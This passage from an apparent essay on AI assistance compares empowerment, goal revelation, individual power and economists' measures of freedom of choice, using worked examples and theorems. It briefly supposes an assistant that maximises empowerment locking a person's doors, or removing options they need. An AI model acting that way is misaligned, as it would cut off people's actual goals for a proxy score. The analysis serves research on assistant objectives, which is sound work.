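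If the switches work, the person can at each step flip any one of them or wait. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work, doors locked | Doors work, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
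| Realised influence | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of achieving each goal | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would lock the doors here, as it would whenever there were more switches than rooms. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. Counting only final states, as the original definition of empowerment does, gives the same ranking. Three steps are enough to reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits), but only five places to stand (2.32 bits).

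Realised influence ranks the two options correctly, because a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying the doors and leaves the switches alone. This supports effective empowerment, which also measures influence that people actually use. But if the person gives up on the doors and flips switches at random to pass the time, realised influence also rises to 9 bits, even though they are still locked in the hall.

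### Controls that do the wrong thing

A person can also influence exactly the things they care about and still fail every time, like someone whose lamp is wired backwards. Suppose someone is equally likely to want to see a friend or go to work, and asks a driverless taxi to take them. The taxi goes to the right place nine times out of ten and otherwise does not start. Anyone who sees where it goes knows what the person wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

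Suppose a fault swaps the two destinations, and the person keeps asking in the same way. Someone who sees the taxi arrive at the office can work out that the passenger wanted to see a friend, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the chance of achieving either goal has fallen from 0.9 to 0, and the floor from 0.53 bits to 0. These numbers come from an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who prove that swapping which behaviour goes with which goal never changes goal revelation. No amount of goal revelation can therefore guarantee that people get what they want.

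Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had noticed a simple version of this problem with keyboards. If someone scrambles the keys, each key still produces its own character, so a keypress carries as much information as before. Their remedy relies on how people react. They assume that people give more erratic commands when controls confuse them, and score an interface by

$$I\big(x_t;\,(s_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

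where $x_t$ is the person's command and the other terms are the states before and after it. An interface scores well if people use a wide range of commands overall but a predictable one in each situation.

They checked this score against more than 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. It predicted how well people did in four of five datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. The score is therefore useful, but a high score is far from a guarantee of success. In one set of Lunar Lander games, the correlation was strongly negative when the score covered only one step ahead. The assistant in those games prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game.

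Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to use a mouse that moved the cursor at the wrong angle, while their method adjusted the angle to raise the score. The method usually settled on either a normal mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. People found the reversed mouse fairly easy to use, because they could see the cursor move and reverse their own movements.

The proof about swapped controls leaves out this kind of learning, since it assumes that people keep behaving as before. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how quickly someone can discover it. Someone moving a cursor gets instant feedback, but someone choosing a pension or an operation may not find out for years, and may not get a second try.

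### Checking a system in use

Individual power depends on what people would do if they had other goals, which records of their behaviour cannot show directly. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another floor, which also allows goals to overlap:

$$\text{Rev} \;\ge\; P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

Here $P$ is the share of sessions in which people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and $K$ is the average number of the $N$ listed goals achieved per session, whether or not anyone wanted them. Suppose there are ten goals, people succeed in 70% of sessions, and two goals are achieved per session on average. A goal chosen at random from the list would be achieved 20% of the time, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.84 bits.

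A positive result from the formula doesn't show that people can achieve their goals. It would still give 0.32 bits if people never achieved the goal they were pursuing, because consistent failure is informative too. To use the formula, someone also has to label the sessions with the goals people were pursuing. The researchers recommend it for monitoring but advise against training a system on it, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measurement corrupts the measurement.

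### How often the measures agree

The switchboard and the swapped controls are extreme cases. For a more ordinary comparison, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 small worlds with 50 states each. In each state, the person chose one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any of the outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

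Across the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The next table shows how closely the measures agreed in ranking the 50 states of a world.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | – |

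These correlations are Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A value of 0.581 means that the two measures rank about 79% of pairs the same way. Because the floor rises with individual power, the last row is also the correlation between empowerment and individual power.

The agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The misses were also small, since the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

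However, these worlds made empowerment and goal revelation unusually likely to agree. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the switchboard to control, and the person always knew the best action, so no controls were swapped. Even so, the correlation between the two measures fell as the worlds grew, from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions.

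### When more influence does help

In worlds like these, wide control does guarantee some ability to achieve goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment if a person makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal, the person always takes the best action, and the exponent $\zeta$ is 1. With a larger exponent, this holds only for a version of empowerment that includes a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. For example, on the free day when the friend cancels half the time and the person then rests at home, empowerment is 1.17 bits and individual power is $\log_2(1 + 1 + 0.5)$, or 1.32 bits.

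The guarantee fails if people make mistakes. Suppose all three options are reliable but the person picks the one they want only half the time. Individual power falls to $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.58 bits, while empowerment stays at 1.58.

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allows for mistakes and for long sequences of choices. It relates effective empowerment, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}$, to the average reward $J$ that the person obtains:

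$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

$\beta$ again measures how well the person chooses, and $e$ is about 2.718. The formula sets a minimum on the person's reward, and quadrupling effective empowerment doubles that minimum.

The proof uses something very close to goal revelation. Over a long enough period, we can learn about future states from the person's actions only by learning what the person wants. Someone whose choices hardly affect their reward will choose almost at random, so their actions will reveal almost nothing about what they want. If a person's actions reveal a lot, then, their choices must make a real difference to their reward.

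The theorem is consistent with the switchboard and taxi examples because its assumptions exclude them. The person in the theorem makes mistakes but knows what each action leads to, so they would learn to ask the faulty taxi for the wrong destination to reach the right one. The theorem also assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. A person in the hall would then be as likely to care about a switch's position as about getting into a room. Myers and colleagues note that other reward distributions would require a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. That correction would amount to a set of goal weights, which the first view was meant to avoid.

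The theorem also assumes that the person could reach every state given unlimited time, which excludes permanent losses such as a broken vase. It further assumes that the measure is calculated over a long enough time horizon, but does not specify how long.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different argument for influence, as preparation for an unknown task. They study agents that practise a set of skills before anyone tells them what to do. The agents choose skills that lead to states as different from one another as possible, which maximises the mutual information between the skill $z$ and the state $s$. The result is

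$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\big[\text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\big] = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

where $\rho$ describes how often the agent visits each state to begin with, $r$ is the reward function it later receives, and $\rho^*$ describes its visits after it has adapted. Regret is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much it had to change. If an adversary picks the worst possible reward function, the best starting point is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information. The reasoning is like that for siting a fire station. To limit the longest journey, you put the station where the farthest house is as near as it can be.

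The theorem assumes an idealised agent that adapts by directly changing how often it visits each state. Real agents have to work out how to do that. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the skills alone are not enough. In general, an agent learns at most one distinct skill per state, while the number of policies that could be best can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, the agent learns at most 10 skills, but up to 59,049 policies could be best.

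This result is also hard to apply to assistants because it compares ways of preparing within one world and does not rank different worlds. The worst-case cost equals the mutual information, which is 1.58 bits when three outcomes can each be reached with certainty and 3 bits when eight can. Someone facing the eight shelf arrangements therefore has more to prepare for than someone choosing between a visit, work and rest, and the theorem gives an assistant no reason to prefer the shelf arrangements.

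### What depends on the environment

The proofs show that, without further assumptions, empowerment cannot guarantee that people can achieve their goals, but they do not show how often an assistant that maximised empowerment would do harm. That depends on how much of what people can control matters to them, and on whether the assistant can increase their control over things that do not matter to them.

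The grid with heavy blocks nearly met the favourable assumptions, since any square could be the person's goal. A computer is more like the hall with the switchboard. An assistant could add thousands of colour schemes and notification sounds far more easily than it could get someone access to a file they need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who made the same point with the specks of dust, think this mismatch is normal in any rich environment. That seems right for most homes and offices, but they cannot test it in their simulation, whose worlds contain nothing irrelevant.

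### Goals that nobody listed

Despite these results, counting states still has an advantage, because it can detect a loss that the list of goals misses. Suppose the person with the shelf wants the ornaments in order of height, which is one of the eight arrangements, but the list of goals contains only "arranged shelf". If an assistant makes every arrangement impossible except an order by colour, the person can still have an arranged shelf, so their individual power does not change. Their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.

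A goal is a set of states, so in a deterministic world, a person who can still reach every state they could reach before can still achieve every goal they could achieve before, including goals nobody has thought of. If a measure instead uses a list of goals, an assistant can destroy the person's chance of achieving an unlisted goal without any penalty. A short list may still protect many unlisted goals if they depend on the same abilities as the listed ones, as the experiments with random auxiliary rewards suggested. But it is unlikely to protect a goal like sorting ornaments by height, because hardly any other goal depends on being able to do that.

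Empowerment protects many outcomes, but each only weakly. If a person can bring about 1,024 outcomes, losing one of them lowers empowerment by only 0.0014 bits, and the assistant can make up for the loss by adding any other outcome, however trivial. Relative reachability counts only losses, so the assistant cannot offset them this way, but the penalty for losing one state in 1,024 is still only about 0.001. By contrast, someone who can achieve ten listed goals loses 0.15 bits of individual power if one of them becomes impossible.

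Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can be badly chosen or manipulated, and consider making every possible state a goal instead. That would protect the person who wants the ornaments in order of height. It would also give the shelf 3 bits of individual power, again ranking it above the choice between a visit, work and rest.

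## How the list of possible goals moves a measure between counting and welfare

Individual power ranks the shelf first if every state counts as a goal, but it ranks the choice between a visit, work and rest first if the list contains four broader goals. Economists ran into the same problem decades ago when they tried to measure how much freedom a menu gives someone.

Standard economics judges a choice by its result. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses an example to explain why that might not be enough. Jill, a new graduate, most wants to be a civil engineer. She might choose engineering from a wide range of jobs, or it might be the only job open to her. She becomes an engineer either way, so a measure based only on her eventual job gives both situations the same score. Economists who wanted to score the wider choice higher had to explain what the jobs she turned down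 were worth to her.

### Three axioms that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus without considering how much anyone would like the options. They proposed three axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No choice | All menus with a single option give the same freedom. |
| More is better | A menu with two options gives more freedom than either option alone. |
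| Independence | Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change which gives more freedom. |

They also assumed that the ranking is consistent, so that if menu A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C. Each axiom sounds plausible, and the only ranking that satisfies all three is the *cardinality rule*, under which a menu with more options gives more freedom.

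In the free day example, suppose the person could arrange the ornaments by height or by colour. By the first axiom, arranging them by height, with no alternative, gives the same freedom as a visit with no alternative. By independence, adding work to both menus keeps them equal, so "height or work" gives the same freedom as "visit or work". The first axiom also makes colour alone equal to work alone, and adding height to both makes "height or colour" equal to "height or work". A choice between two arrangements of a shelf therefore gives as much freedom as a choice between seeing a friend and going to work.

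The first of the general proof's two steps shows that menus of the same size are always equal. Menus with one option are equal by the first axiom. Suppose all menus with $k$ options are equal, and let A and B be menus with $k+1$ options each. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus with $k$ options. These are equal, so by independence A and B are equal too. If A and B share nothing, let B′ be B with one option replaced by one of A's. B′ shares an option with A and at least one with B, so it is equal to both, and A and B are therefore equal.

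The other step is to show that larger menus give more freedom. The second axiom ranks "$x$ or $y$" above $x$ alone. By adding the same options to both sides, one at a time, we can show that adding $y$ to any menu increases freedom. If A is larger than B, some part of A has as many options as B and gives the same freedom, and the rest of A adds more.

When people always get the option they pick, empowerment is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of options. This rises with $N$, so empowerment ranks menus in the same order as the cardinality rule. Anyone who accepts the three axioms has a reason to accept that ranking in these cases, including the higher rank it gives the shelf.

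### Which axiom is at fault

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a naive principle. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) quotes the passage in which they blame independence for ignoring how similar the options are. Suppose one menu contains only an arrangement of ornaments by height and another contains only a visit to a friend. We then add to both menus the same arrangement with two ornaments swapped. Independence makes the resulting menus equal, although the first offers two nearly identical arrangements and the second offers a choice between an arrangement and a visit.

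Klemisch-Ahlert considers a measure of range that would avoid this. It represents each option as a point in space, such as a bundle of goods, and a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region that the existing options span. If someone's options already range from zero to eight hours of work a day, adding a four-hour day gives them no more freedom, but adding a ten-hour day does. The measure accounts for how similar the options are, but not for how good they are. Shifting every option by the same amount leaves freedom unchanged, so a choice between jobs that pay £10 and £20 an hour gives as much freedom as a choice between jobs that pay £30 and £40.

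The best-known objection to counting is that it ignores the quality of the options. Foster gives a version based on Sen, in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. One menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another a bad, an awful and a dismal one. The cardinality rule ranks them equally. If a fourth, miserable option is added to the second menu, the rule ranks the second menu above the first.

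Foster thinks the main fault is the axiom that all single options give the same freedom. To test this, he weakens the other two axioms, requiring only that adding an option never reduces freedom and keeping only the half of independence that concerns adding options. The rankings that still satisfy all three axioms count options up to some limit and treat all menus at or above that limit as equal. With a limit of three, the shelf ties with the choice between a visit, work and rest, and with a limit of one, all menus tie, but no limit ranks the visit, work and rest above the shelf.

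That is good evidence about quality. If an option's nature makes no difference when it is the only one available, the other axioms don't let it make a difference when there are more options. But Klemisch-Ahlert's measure of range also treats all single options as equal, and it avoids simple counting because it violates even the half of independence that Foster kept. So the two diagnoses are compatible, since independence causes the trouble with similar options and the axiom about single options causes the trouble with bad ones.

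Klemisch-Ahlert also tries dropping the axiom about single options. Each option then gets its own positive weight, and a menu's freedom is the sum of its weights. If each arrangement of the shelf has a weight of 0.1 and everything else a weight of 1, the three menus score 0.8, 3 and 1. The sums satisfy the other two axioms whatever positive weights are used. A comparison between two menus holds for all possible weights only when one menu contains everything on the other. A choice between a visit, work and rest therefore gives more freedom than a choice between a visit and work, but comparing either with the shelf requires choosing the weights first.

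Foster argues that if we know what a person prefers, supporters of the axiom about single options need to explain why a measure of freedom should ignore those preferences. Some would answer that the measure should be neutral between good and bad options, though philosophers dispute this. Economists mostly chose to include preferences in their measures.

### One known preference

A *preference*, in economics, ranks all the options from best to worst. Like a reward function, it can be written as numbers, with $u(x)$ for the value of option $x$. The *indirect utility* of a menu $M$ is the value of its best option:

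$$V(M) = \max_{x \in M} u(x)$$

For someone who wants rest, the shelf has an indirect utility of 0, the choice between a visit, work and rest has 1, and the comfortable rest has 1.5. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, describe ranking menus by indirect utility as the standard approach in economics. They note that it values an extra option only if the option leads to a better choice.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) uses two options to show how much depends on what one wants to measure. Suppose a person prefers $x$ to $y$.

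| What the ranking is meant to capture | Ranking of the three possible menus |
|---|---|
| Only the quality of the final choice (indirect utility) | "$x$ or $y$" ties with $x$ alone, and both beat $y$ alone |
| The quality of the choice and the freedom to make it | "$x$ or $y$" beats $x$ alone, which beats $y$ alone |
| Only the freedom to choose | "$x$ or $y$" beats $x$ alone, which ties with $y$ alone |

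Indirect utility values a menu by the welfare the person will get from it, so it gives freedom no value apart from welfare, at least if welfare means getting what one prefers. An assistant could remove every option except the best one without changing the score. Jill's menu scores the same whether she chose engineering from fifty jobs or other people had ruled out the other forty-nine.

Foster also derives indirect utility from axioms, and one of them explains why the measure ignores variety. Under this axiom, if an option gives at least as much freedom as each of two menus, it gives at least as much as the two combined. For example, if a comfortable rest is at least as good as a visit and at least as good as work, it must be at least as good as a choice between them. That is reasonable for someone who is certain to want rest, but much less so for someone who might wake up wanting to visit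 or work instead.

Economists have also tried combining quality with quantity. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, whose results Foster reviews, ranked menus by their best option and broke ties by the number of options, then tried the reverse. For someone who wants rest, the first ranking favours the comfortable rest and the second favours the shelf. Sen instead proposed ranking one menu at least as high as a second if each option on the second can be paired with its own option on the first that is at least as good. This rule puts three wonderful options above three dismal ones, but it cannot rank any two of the menus for the free day. Foster finds these combinations ad hoc unless someone can explain why options that a person will never choose should matter to that person.

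### Several possible preferences

One explanation is that the person may not yet know what they will want. The economist David Kreps published an influential analysis of this in 1979, calling it preference for flexibility. In his analysis, as in Foster's, a person gets a menu, then learns which of several possible preferences they have, and then picks an option. If Jill thinks she might come to prefer teaching to engineering, keeping both open is useful to her now, even though she will eventually turn one down.

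Foster's measure, *effective freedom*, compares menus under every preference the person might turn out to have. If $u_j$ gives the values of the options under preference $j$, then menu A has at least as much effective freedom as menu B when

$$\max_{a \in A} u_j(a) \ge \max_{b \in B} u_j(b) \quad \text{for every } j$$

If this holds and A's best option is strictly better under at least one preference, A has more effective freedom. If A's best option is better under one preference and B's is better under another, the measure does not rank them.

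His example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some evenings she is in a dancing mood and values a film at the number of dance scenes minus the number of fight scenes. On others she is in a fighting mood and values it at fights minus dances. One film has five more dances than fights, another has equal numbers, and a third has three more fights than dances. The table shows the value of the best film on each menu.

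| Menu | In a dancing mood | In a fighting mood | Average, if the moods are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Balanced film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dance or balanced film | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced or fight film | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dance or fight film | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three films | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Kamala's preference between any two films depends on which of her two moods she is in, so effective freedom cannot rank one film above another. It can still rank some menus. A menu of the dance film and the fight film has more effective freedom than a menu of the dance film and the balanced one, because it is as good in a dancing mood and better in a fighting mood. Adding the balanced film to the dance and fight films makes no difference, since she would not choose it in either mood. The cardinality rule would rank the menu of all three films above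 any menu of two.

This depends on Kamala finding out her mood before she chooses the film. If she had to book a ticket first, the balanced film might be useful after all. A cautious person who compared worst cases would book it, because either of the others could leave her with a negative value. Similarly, an assistant that keeps options open for someone's future goals helps only if the person will know what they want by the time they have to choose.

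Effective freedom also gives the intuitive answer to Sen's objection. If every preference on the list ranks each wonderful option above each dismal one, then one wonderful option gives a person more effective freedom than all the dismal ones together. Adding a second wonderful option increases effective freedom if some preference on the list ranks it above the first.

The drawback is that a single preference can block a comparison. Effective freedom cannot rank the comfortable rest against the choice between a visit, work and ordinary rest, because someone who wants the visit does better with the choice and someone who wants rest does better with the comfortable rest. This would be true even if the comfort were worth only 1.01 instead of 1.5. But the measure would rank a menu of a visit, work and comfortable rest above both.

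### Adding probabilities

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, agreed in 1995 that freedom depends on having more than one possible preference. But he thought a useful measure must be able to rank any two menus. As Foster describes it, Arrow's measure gives each preference a probability $p_j$ and takes the average indirect utility:

$$U_p(M) = \sum_j p_j \max_{x \in M} u_j(x)$$

This is closely related to the calculation in an assistance game where the assistant expects to learn the person's goal before having to act on it. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow pointed out difficulties in existing ways of formalising freedom and mildly defended his own reading of freedom as flexibility.

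On the free day, suppose there is no chance that the person wants to arrange the shelf, and let $p$ be the probability that they want rest. The choice between a visit, work and rest is worth 1 whatever they want. The comfortable rest is worth $1.5p$. Arrow's measure therefore favours the choice when $p$ is below two thirds and the comfortable rest when $p$ is above two thirds.

| Probability of wanting rest | Visit, work or rest | Comfortable rest |
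|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.35 |

The two-thirds threshold for taking choices away depends on the value assigned to comfortable rest. If that rest is worth $v$ to someone who wants rest, the threshold is $1/v$. At a value of 1.1, the assistant would need to be about 91% sure that the person wants rest before it removed the visit and work, but at a value of 3 it would need to be only a third sure. Somebody has to decide how much comfort is worth compared with seeing a friend, and that decision affects the result as much as the probabilities do.

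Kamala's films show the same problem. With equally likely moods, Arrow's measure ranks "dance or balanced" above "balanced or fight", by 2.5 to 1.5. If we double all her values in a fighting mood, she still prefers the same films in each mood, but "balanced or fight" now scores 3 and ranks higher. Effective freedom is unaffected, because it only compares values within the same mood.

Foster shows that one menu has at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when Arrow's measure ranks it at least as high for every possible set of probabilities. As a middle course, he suggests considering a range of probabilities and accepting a ranking only if it holds throughout that range. If the assistant knew only that the probability of wanting rest was between 0.7 and 0.9, it could conclude that the comfortable rest was better, but if the range was 0.6 to 0.8, it could not rank the two menus.

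### From one preference to all of them

Foster's main result is that indirect utility and the cardinality rule are opposite extreme cases of the same measure. They differ in the list of preferences that the person might have.

If the list contains only one preference, effective freedom compares the best options under that preference. That is indirect utility.

If the list contains every possible ranking of the options, menu A has at least as much effective freedom as menu B only if A contains every option in B. Otherwise, some ranking puts an option that only B has above all others, and B is better under that ranking. This rule, called *set inclusion*, leaves most pairs of menus unranked.

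Counting can fill the gaps. For any menu, Foster collects every option that the menu can match, meaning that under each preference on the list the menu contains something at least as good. The options on the menu itself always qualify, since each is as good as itself. He calls this the *effective opportunity set* and measures freedom by its size. The three menus for the free day contain twelve different options between them, and their effective opportunity sets have these sizes:

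| Preferences on the list | Eight shelf arrangements | Visit, work or rest | Comfortable rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants rest | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| The four goals: shelf, visit, work, rest | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Every possible ranking of the twelve options | 8 | 3 | 1 |

For someone who is certain to want rest, the comfortable rest is at least as good as any of the twelve options. Each preference we add to the list can only remove options from the set, because it adds another way for an option to be better than everything on the menu. Once the list contains every possible ranking, only the options on the menu remain, and these are the options that the cardinality rule counts.

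A sensible list of goals is not enough to stop the measure in the middle row from counting equivalent options separately. The eight arrangements are equally good under all four preferences, yet they add eight to the total. If we treated them as a single option, the row would read 1, 3 and 2, and the choice between a visit, work and rest would rank first. Individual power ranks that choice first without this adjustment because it counts goals instead of options.

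Arrow's measure can also range from welfare to counting. If one preference has a probability of 1, the average is that preference's indirect utility. The measure ranks menus by their number of options if every ranking is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. For the twelve options, leaving out rankings with ties, the shelf then scores about 11.6, the choice between a visit, work and rest scores 9.75, and the comfortable rest scores 6.5. Larger menus score higher because they are more likely to include something near the top of whichever ranking the person has.

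### The same ends in the AI measures

Krakovna and colleagues found a similar relationship between counting states and measuring attainable utility. They write both as special cases of one formula:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, and $x$ is an item on a list of things that might be valuable. $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at $x$, $w_x$ is the weight given to $x$, and $f$ determines whether the measure penalises only losses or any change. The list contains every state in relative reachability and reward functions in attainable utility preservation.

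Suppose the list has one reward function for each state, which pays 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can be in each state only once per episode. Attainable utility is then the same as reachability. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a state is two steps away, both are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent could stay in the state and collect 1 at every step, its attainable utility would be ten times as high. At the other extreme, if the list has a single reward function, attainable utility is the most the agent could get under that function, which is its indirect utility.

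Individual power is also closely tied to empowerment when every outcome is a goal, although the two are not always equal. When people always get the option they pick, both are $\log_2 N$. When chance plays a part, Heitzig and Potham's theorem about a single, perfectly made choice puts individual power at least as high as empowerment. With the exponent $\zeta$ at 1, as the theorem requires, individual power is $\log_2 Z$, where

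$$Z = \sum_s \max_a \Pr(s \mid a)$$

adds up the best chance the person has of bringing about each outcome $s$ by some action $a$. The proof divides each of these chances by $Z$, so that they add up to 1 and form a set of reference probabilities. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as its reference probability. An outcome can therefore carry at most $\log_2 Z$ bits of information about the action.

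In the earlier example, a friend cancels half the time and leaves the person alone in a café. If the goals are the visit, work and rest, then with $\zeta$ still at 1 the sum is 2.5 and individual power is 1.32 bits. If every outcome is a goal, being alone in the café adds another 0.5, which brings the sum to 3 and individual power to 1.58 bits, the same as empowerment. The cancelled visits no longer lower individual power, because sitting alone in the café now counts as something the person might have wanted.

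For the free day, the list of goals gives these results:

| What the person might want | Measure | Eight shelf arrangements | Visit, work or rest | Comfortable rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the twelve outcomes | Individual power | 3 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Any one of the four goals | Individual power | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Rest | Indirect utility | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the list has only one goal, individual power depends on the person's chance of achieving it. It still differs from indirect utility in that a capability cannot exceed 1, so the extra comfort does not count. Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which a robot starts with no idea what someone wants, learns from their behaviour, and replaces the sum over goals with an average weighted by its current estimates. Depending on how quickly the robot learned and forgot, it would act more like an assistant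 or more like a protector of general abilities.

If we apply that average to the free day, with no chance that the person wants the shelf, the choice between a visit, work and rest scores 1. The comfortable rest scores $p$, so it equals the choice only when the robot is certain that the person wants rest. Under Arrow's measure the two are equal at two thirds, only because that measure gives comfort extra value. Capping every goal at 1 therefore leads even a fairly confident robot to preserve the choice, but it ignores how well a goal is achieved.

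A longer list of goals can get around the cap. Suppose that instead of rest alone, the list includes resting, resting somewhere quiet, resting on a good mattress and resting in a warm room. Comfortable rest achieves all four, while ordinary rest achieves only the first. Someone whose only option is comfortable rest would then have $\log_2 4$ = 2 bits of individual power, while someone who could choose between a visit, work and ordinary rest would still have 1.58 bits. The person with no choice would count as more powerful because the list describes one kind of benefit in more detail than the others. Heitzig and Potham warn about this sort of distortion, in which some goals come in many more variations than others.

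### Does counting assume anything about goals?

Foster's result undermines one argument for counting. Designers of assistants often leave out goals because they do not know what a person wants. That ignorance justifies counting options only if the designer considers every possible ranking of them, including rankings that put one order of the ornaments above every friend and every job. Designers always know more than that, because even if they do not know whether a particular person wants to work or see a friend, they know that either wish is more common than wanting the blue vase to the left of the green one. Foster also thinks Arrow's measure reduces to counting only under unrealistic assumptions.

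The result does not refute people who count options for a different reason. Pattanaik and Xu were interested in the value of freedom in itself, whether or not the extra options turn out to be useful. Their ranking matches the one Arrow's measure gives when every preference is equally likely, but people can rank menus the same way for different reasons. Showing that freedom has no value of its own would require an argument about value beyond the mathematical result.

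A list of moderate length does not strike a balance between freedom and welfare, because Arrow's measure is an average of the welfare a person would get under different preferences, however many preferences there are. More uncertainty about those preferences makes a varied menu more valuable, but only because the person is more likely to need the variety. If Jill is certain to want engineering, and the list contains only preferences she might actually have, closing every other job to her does not lower the measure.

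Effective freedom also does not depend on how a person comes to have a preference. Foster remarks that the ranking of menus would be the same whether the preference was set by nature, the person's mother or the person. He treats the origin of preferences as a separate question about the process of choosing, but it is central to autonomy.

Foster allows other interpretations of the list of preferences. It could, for instance, include preferences that Jill could have had but doesn't. Closing the other jobs would then reduce her freedom even if she was certain about engineering. But unlike a forecast of what she will want, such a list can't be checked against her behaviour, because data about what she does can't be used to decide which of the preferences she lacks ought to count.

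## Is deciding which goals count a judgement about the person's good?

Someone has to decide which goals to count and how much weight to give each one. If they go by how worthwhile each goal is, a high score may mean only that a person has worthwhile things to do. The philosopher Ian Carter thinks such a score does not measure freedom at all.

### Freedom as such

Suppose a measure gives a person 3 points if they can visit a friend, 2 if they can go to work and 0 if they can spend the evening gambling. Someone who can do all three scores 5. But we could convey the same information without mentioning freedom, by saying that this person can do one thing worth 3 and another worth 2. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) credits this point to the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, who concluded that we don't need to talk about how much freedom people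 have overall. Carter agrees that such talk is redundant if the measure weights options by their worth, so he leaves worth out of the measure.

If the casino closes, the person still scores 5, but Carter thinks they have lost something. In his terms, the freedom to visit a friend has *specific value*, which comes from what the visit is worth. Freedom also has *non-specific value*, the value of having options apart from what any particular option is worth. A score that adds up only the worth of the options leaves out non-specific value.

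*Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2016) lists five reasons, some from Carter's earlier work, for a state to avoid judging between its citizens' values. These are also reasons to think that freedom has this second kind of value. The state may be wrong about what is worthwhile. Society makes progress when people try ways of living that others think are pointless. Even a correct view does not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice as well as in theory. Acting on one's own values is part of a good life. And it is unfair to force people to live by reasons they reasonably reject. All five apply to an AI assistant too, since it can be wrong about what is worthwhile and can close off people's options.

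The arguments from fallibility and progress don't quite show that freedom has value as such. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that gambling is worthwhile could give it a small positive weight, which would allow for the doubt without appealing to non-specific value. But this works only for options the evaluator can describe. In 1800, nobody could have given a weight to the freedom to write software. The two arguments are therefore strongest for options whose worth nobody can estimate yet.

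Another argument is that an option can matter to a person who would never use it, even if using it would be a mistake. Someone who stays at home with the door unlocked is there by choice. If somebody locks the door, the person is still at home, but their decision to stay no longer makes any difference. Since this argument doesn't depend on the option being worthwhile, it comes closer to showing that freedom has value as such.

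### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor gave the best-known counterexample to measuring freedom by counting in 1979. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Traffic lights stop many people several times a day, whereas only a minority worship in public, most of them about once a week. A measure that counted restricted acts could therefore rank Albania as the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd, because religion matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

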